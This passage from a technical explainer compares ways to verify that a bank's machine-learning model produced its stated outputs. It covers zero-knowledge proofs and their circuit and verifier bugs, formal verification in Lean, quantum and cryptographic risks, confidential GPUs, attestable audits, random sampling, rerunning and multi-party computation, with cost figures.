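If a circuit lacks a constraint, a dishonest bank can prove an output that the model never produced. The verifier sees only the proof, which looks the same as an honest one. According to Xue and colleagues, attackers have used circuits with missing constraints to forge transactions in deployed zero-knowledge systems.

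Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a missing constraint. A developer who runs the model on 1,000 inputs and proves each result will see 1,000 valid proofs, because correctly computed values satisfy the constraints whether or not one is missing. To find the fault, the developer has to look for incorrect values that also satisfy the constraints.

In formal verification, the developer writes down what the circuit should compute, then proves that any values satisfying the constraints must give that result. For the ReLU neuron in the integers modulo 97, the prover supplies a sign bit *b*, which is 0 or 1, and a magnitude *m* below 32. These two determine everything else, so there are only 64 cases, and the output is right in every one. Without the limit on *m*, there would be 194 cases, including one where the neuron wrongly outputs 94. A 250-bit field has too many cases to list, so the developer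 needs a general mathematical proof, which a computer can check.

Optimising a circuit can introduce the same fault. Xue and colleagues' tool for removing redundant checks, published in September 2026, avoids this. It works out facts about each value, such as its possible range, and records which constraints each fact depends on, which shows when two checks rely on each other.

In tests on circuits with up to 25.3 million constraints, the tool cut proving time by a third on average and by up to 72.8%. Older optimisers, which do not analyse the values, removed at most 0.4% of the constraints in the same circuits.

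The smaller circuit accepts nothing that the original would have rejected, but it also lacks any constraint that the compiler left out of the original. ZKMLOps does not solve this problem either, because it treats the proof software as trusted code. A digital signature on a compiler shows who released it but does not show that its circuits include every necessary constraint.

### A bug in the verifier

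A verifier can accept a false proof even if the circuit is correct. Researchers have published several weaknesses in real implementations of the Fiat–Shamir method. For example, some left part of the public data out of the hash.

Developers can also verify this part formally. *ArkLib* is a Lean library for doing so with short proof systems such as zkSNARKs, and FlashProve's developers used Lean to prove their protocol and a slow version of its verifier correct. An auditor can also run two verifiers written by different developers, which are unlikely to have the same bug. But if both verifiers follow the same flawed protocol description, they will both accept the false proof.

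A formal proof can be valid even when its theorem guarantees too little to be useful. Suppose Lean confirms that whenever the verifier accepts, some set of weights gives the stated score. That theorem could be correct but nearly worthless, because it doesn't require the weights to be the ones the model's owner committed to, and almost any score can be obtained with some set of weights. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes formal proofs easier to write, deciding what to prove becomes the hard part. They work for a verification company, but *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, also warns that checking the theorem's wording often takes human experts. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) adds that readers should run some tests on AI-generated Lean code before they trust it.

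In August 2026, Lean's developers reported flaws in its kernel, the program that checks proofs. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and users can recheck a proof with all of them. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of these under close human supervision and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. A compiler bug could still undermine that kernel, so the developers also had AI translate it into another programming language. None of the kernels can detect that a theorem leaves out the commitment.

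The location of a bug determines whether old proofs are still useful. If the verifier skipped a check, the auditor can run a corrected version on the archived proofs, and the false ones will fail. If the circuit lacked a constraint, the archived proofs apply to the faulty circuit and the bank has to make new ones. A change to the Fiat–Shamir hashing also requires new proofs, because it changes the random numbers, so even honestly generated proofs will no longer pass. The bank should therefore keep the weights, the applications and the randomness used in its commitments for as long as anyone might question a decision.

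### When the cryptography weakens

Anyone with a large quantum computer could use Shor's 1994 algorithm to forge new KZG and Groth16 proofs, so auditors would have to stop accepting them.

An honest proof from 2027 would still be correct in 2045, but the auditor could no longer tell it from a forgery made in 2045 and dated 2027. The bank could then forge a proof that it had treated an applicant properly, or dismiss a genuine but embarrassing proof as somebody else's forgery.

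A trusted timestamp can help an old proof keep its value. At the end of each year, the bank can combine all its proofs, verifying keys and commitments in one Merkle tree and have an independent service sign and date the root. The service's signature must resist attacks by quantum computers.

For their example audit, Scaramuzza and co-authors accept a proof system vulnerable to quantum computers, because they expect its proofs to matter for only five to ten years. They suggest that the bank could repeat the audit with a hash-based system if forecasts changed. That works only if the bank still has the old files and is willing to cooperate.

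Weaknesses can also come from new mathematics. On 2 December 2026, eight technology companies backed a US government call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers (Anthropic, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI each announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not immediately threaten the public or affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

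The two companies named no algorithms, so nobody outside the small group with access can tell whether the findings affect zero-knowledge proofs. The findings might concern elliptic curves, which KZG and Groth16 depend on, or something unrelated. Hash-based proofs are probably safer, since NIST's post-quantum standards use common hash functions. But many proof systems use newer hashes such as Poseidon, which those standards do not include.

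NIST's post-quantum standards cover encryption and digital signatures, so adopting them would protect a bank's connections and timestamps but not its KZG-based proofs. The bank would have to replace that proof system separately. New designs carry risks too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected.

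The December announcement also shows a limit of timestamps. A timestamp helps only if nobody could forge proofs on that date, and whoever discovers a weakness may keep it secret for some time. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. If the weaknesses turn out to affect a proof system, auditors will need those dates to decide which old proofs they can still trust.

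## When is another way of checking better?

An applicant who checks a zero-knowledge proof does not have to trust the bank, a chip maker or another checker. But for a large language model, making the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, so a method with weaker guarantees may be the better choice.

| Method | What the applicant or auditor must trust | What stays hidden | Computing needed, compared with an ordinary run | Can someone check the evidence months later? |
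|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of every answer | The proof system and its software | The weights | 70 to 341 times as much for large language models | Yes, unless the cryptography breaks |
| Trusted execution environment | The chip's maker, and that nobody has tampered with the chip | The weights and inputs, from whoever runs the machine | 1.01 to 1.4 times as much on recent GPUs | Yes, if a trusted timestamp predates any leak of the signing key |
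| Proofs for a random sample | The proof system, and a draw that nobody could predict | The weights | At a 1% rate, a hundredth of the work of proving everything | Yes, for the sampled answers |
| Rerunning by a trusted party | That party | Nothing, from that party | One extra run for each answer checked | Only if the weights, inputs and software survive |
| Computation split among several parties | That the parties do not collude | The weights and inputs, from each party | 100 to 10,000 times as much | Not without trusting the parties |

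The lower figure for full proofs comes from FlashProve and the upper from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, which measured zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model. Proving took 341 times as long as ordinary inference for 1,024 tokens and 249 times as long for 2,048. The ratio fell because doubling the number of tokens added only 42% to the proving time.

### Secure hardware

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode, which extends a trusted execution environment from the main processor to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compared a server with this mode on and off. With the mode off, the server produced 17.7% more tokens per second from a 7-billion-parameter model and 21.1% more from a 30-billion-parameter one. The test ran without Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts a machine, so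 it measured the speed of the hardware but not of a fully secured system.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that confidential mode reduces performance on the newer B200 by only 1 to 3% when the software is well configured. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company. With standard software, the loss was 30 to 40%, mainly because every command to the GPU passes through an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, generating a token took 181 commands, and confidential mode made it 2.4 times slower. Bundling the commands into a single submission reduced the slowdown to 4%.

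Checking the attestation also takes little time. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.2 seconds for the processor and GPU together, and a customer can run the check once per session.

None of these benchmarks tests whether the hardware is secure. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the links between GPUs, though the next generation encrypts both. *πCreds* (2026) cites a practical attack that extracts a processor's signing key by intercepting traffic to its memory. Anyone with that key can forge attestations. Chip makers' security guarantees exclude physical attacks, which is a serious gap when the bank owns the machine. Renting the machine from an independent cloud company would make such an attack harder, but the applicant would then have to trust that company too.

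### Audits in which neither side sees the other's secrets

With a zero-knowledge proof of a test score, the bank has to see the test questions to run its model on them. Secure hardware can hide the questions from the bank and the weights from the auditor. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, give this procedure:

1. The auditor and the model's owner each check the hardware's attestation, then send it their files in encrypted form.
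2. The hardware runs the auditor's test on the model and produces a single score.
3. It signs the score together with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes the result in a public log.
4. Customers later send their questions to secure hardware that runs the same model. Each answer comes with a signed record linking it to the audited model and its score.

An auditor could reuse a secret test without letting the model's owner train the next model on it. Customers can keep their records and show them to a regulator or a court later.

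The test ran an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on Amazon's secure hardware, which had no GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a GPU, so the secure hardware was about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU. The 2026 measurements on confidential GPUs suggest that most of this extra cost is now avoidable.

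Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can rely on the maker it trusts. This makes a false result less likely to go unnoticed but puts the secrets at greater risk, because a flaw in any one machine could expose them.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes similar records for individual decisions. A funding agency would score each grant proposal in secure hardware and keep a signed, dated record with hashes of the proposal, the model and the scoring rules. An appeal board could then check that the agency used the declared model and rules, but not that the score was fair. Bicakci rejects zero-knowledge proofs because they take too much computing for models of this size. FlashProve has since weakened that argument for short texts, but a grant proposal would far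 exceed its limit of 1,024 tokens.

### Proving a random sample

Suppose a share f of a bank's N answers is false, and an auditor asks for a proof of each answer with probability a. Any given answer is both false and checked with probability af, so the chance that all the false ones escape is

(1 − af)^N.

With 10,000 answers and a = 0.001, the auditor checks about ten. A bank that replaced every answer would escape with probability 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005, but a bank that falsified 1% of its answers would escape about 90% of the time. Requiring proofs for 300 answers, or 3% of the total, would catch the bank that falsified 1% of them 95% of the time, as in the earlier audit example. A bank that falsified one applicant's answer would still escape 97% of the time, so applicants should also be able to request a proof of their own decision.

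The bank must commit to all its answers before anyone draws the sample, for instance by publishing a Merkle root over them. Otherwise it could use the approved model only for the applicants in the sample.

Sampling can also reduce the work of proving a single answer. In *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the provider runs the model normally, in floating-point arithmetic, and commits to a record of the intermediate values. A hash of the commitment then selects random pieces of the computation to prove. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, proving k random pieces exposes the error with probability 1 − (1 − σ)^k.

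The default threshold is σ = 0.5, with 105 pieces checked from each of three groups. A provider that cheats on half of the computation then has a 1 in 2^105 chance of escaping 105 checks. The chance has to be this small because a provider working alone could retry up to 2^64 times. The formal guarantee does not cover a provider that cheats on less than half of the computation. Lowering the threshold to a tenth would take 2,073 checks in total instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much proving.

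Song's method avoids FlashProve's mismatch between the served model and its integer version, but it is not yet fast. A proof for a model with only 600 million parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, even with fewer checks than the default. Song has also not yet proved that this version of the method is zero-knowledge.

### The comparison in the ZKMLOps paper

Scaramuzza et al. compare full proofs with several alternatives. Their figures for proving one answer in 1,000 are unreliable because even three runs of 300 inputs each would be expected to produce only about one proof in total.

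For the logistic regression, they report an average of 1.49 milliseconds per answer, compared with 594 milliseconds for a full proof. They call this a saving of four orders of magnitude, but it is about 400-fold. Roughly two full proofs in 900 inputs would give that average. Over a long run, the average would be about 0.6 milliseconds, nearly 1,000 times less than a full proof.

For the small neural network, the reported time per answer is 4.8 microseconds with sampling and 6.7 microseconds without any proofs. Sampling cannot make a model run faster, so the test probably included no proofs, which would happen about 40% of the time. The long-run average with sampling would be around 730 microseconds, about 150 times the reported 4.8.

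Their figures for secure hardware are out of date. They come from tests of small image classifiers on early Intel processors, which could protect only 90 to 256 megabytes of memory. The overheads of 1.05 to 2.13 times are partly due to that limit and are of little use for estimating overheads on current GPUs.

### Rerunning the model

A supervisor or hired auditor who has the weights can rerun the model and compare the answers. Song points out that the checker also needs the full prompt, including any instructions hidden from the user, and the random seed that the server used to choose tokens. Companies with closed models don't give customers any of these, so applicants cannot use this method themselves.

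The two runs may differ even if the provider is honest. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about verifying AI systems, explains that a GPU can get different results by adding the same numbers in a different order. A tiny difference can change which token the model picks, and every later token may then differ. If the checker allows for such differences, a dishonest provider has some room to cheat. A credit scorer that uses only integers should give identical answers on any machine.

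If the parties can't agree on one checker, several checkers can rerun the model, and only one of them has to be honest. When two get different results, a referee can find the first step where they disagree and recompute only that step.

The check can be repeated months later only if someone has kept the weights, inputs and software, and perhaps a similar GPU. Anyone without access to them has to rely on the checker's report.

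### Splitting the computation

Several parties can also run the whole model together using secure multi-party computation. Each party holds a random-looking share of every secret number. Modulo 97, for example, a weight of 3 can be split into shares of 40 and 60, because they add up to 100, which is equivalent to 3. To multiply the weight by a public input of 4, one party computes 40 × 4 ≡ 63 and the other computes 60 × 4 ≡ 46. The results add up to 109, which is equivalent to 12, or 3 × 4.

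If the input is secret too, the parties have to exchange messages for each multiplication, and functions such as ReLU require many more. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts the overhead at two to four orders of magnitude.

Two parties that combined their shares would learn the weights. In the simplest protocols, a party could also return a wrong result without being caught. According to Scaramuzza and co-authors, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* addresses this by mixing test inputs with the real ones. They report a time of 22.1 seconds for one token from a 7-billion-parameter model. FlashProve took 58 seconds to prove a 1,024-token request to a much larger model, so splitting the computation no longer has a clear advantage in speed.

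Its main advantage is that it keeps an applicant's data secret from the bank. It provides poor evidence for later audits, because anyone who reads the signed records afterwards still has to trust that the parties did not collude.

### How ready are full proofs?

Scaramuzza et al. recommend full proofs for occasional audits, in which an auditor checks one decision, perhaps months later, without trusting any hardware. This is sound advice for small credit models. They also extend it to models with millions of parameters, but that is based on their doubtful MobileNet timings. A signed attestation can also be kept and checked later, but a proof remains convincing even if a chip's signing key leaks.

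*Beyond Training*, a September 2026 taxonomy, is more sceptical about proofs for frontier models. It rates 20 ways of governing AI systems in use on a four-point scale. It rates zero-knowledge proofs of inference as "requires R&D", or five to ten years away. It rates attestation by secure hardware as "near-term", or two to three years away, because the hardware exists but none of the four large providers it examined offers attestation through its model interface. One author assigned the ratings, and a second person checked seven of them, agreeing on five and differing by one point on the other two.

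Anthropic published FlashProve less than eight weeks later. The taxonomy rates a system that supplies a proof with every answer, and FlashProve's overhead is still too high for most large services to do that. But the proofs are already practical for a few disputed or randomly chosen short answers, and a wait of five to ten years now looks too pessimistic.

The *AViD Workshop 2026* report says that current secure hardware systems are usually unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. It also says that attestation would probably not be enough against a government that controls the data centre. *Beyond Training* finds none of its 20 mechanisms adequate against an operator with a state's resources.

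### Attesting every answer and proving a few

A bank can use secure hardware for all its answers and save zero-knowledge proofs for disputes. Suppose its language model writes 10,000 short letters a day and 50 applicants dispute theirs. At FlashProve's speed, proving those 50 letters in batches would take eight or nine minutes on one GPU.

This works only if the attestation and the proof refer to the same weights, so the secure hardware should compute and sign the commitment that the proofs use. The bank should also serve the integer version of the model to avoid rounding mismatches.

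The auditor can also check a random sample of letters with zero-knowledge proofs, in case someone has stolen the hardware's signing key. Proving 300 letters a day would take about 47 minutes on one GPU, and this check would still work if every attestation were forged.
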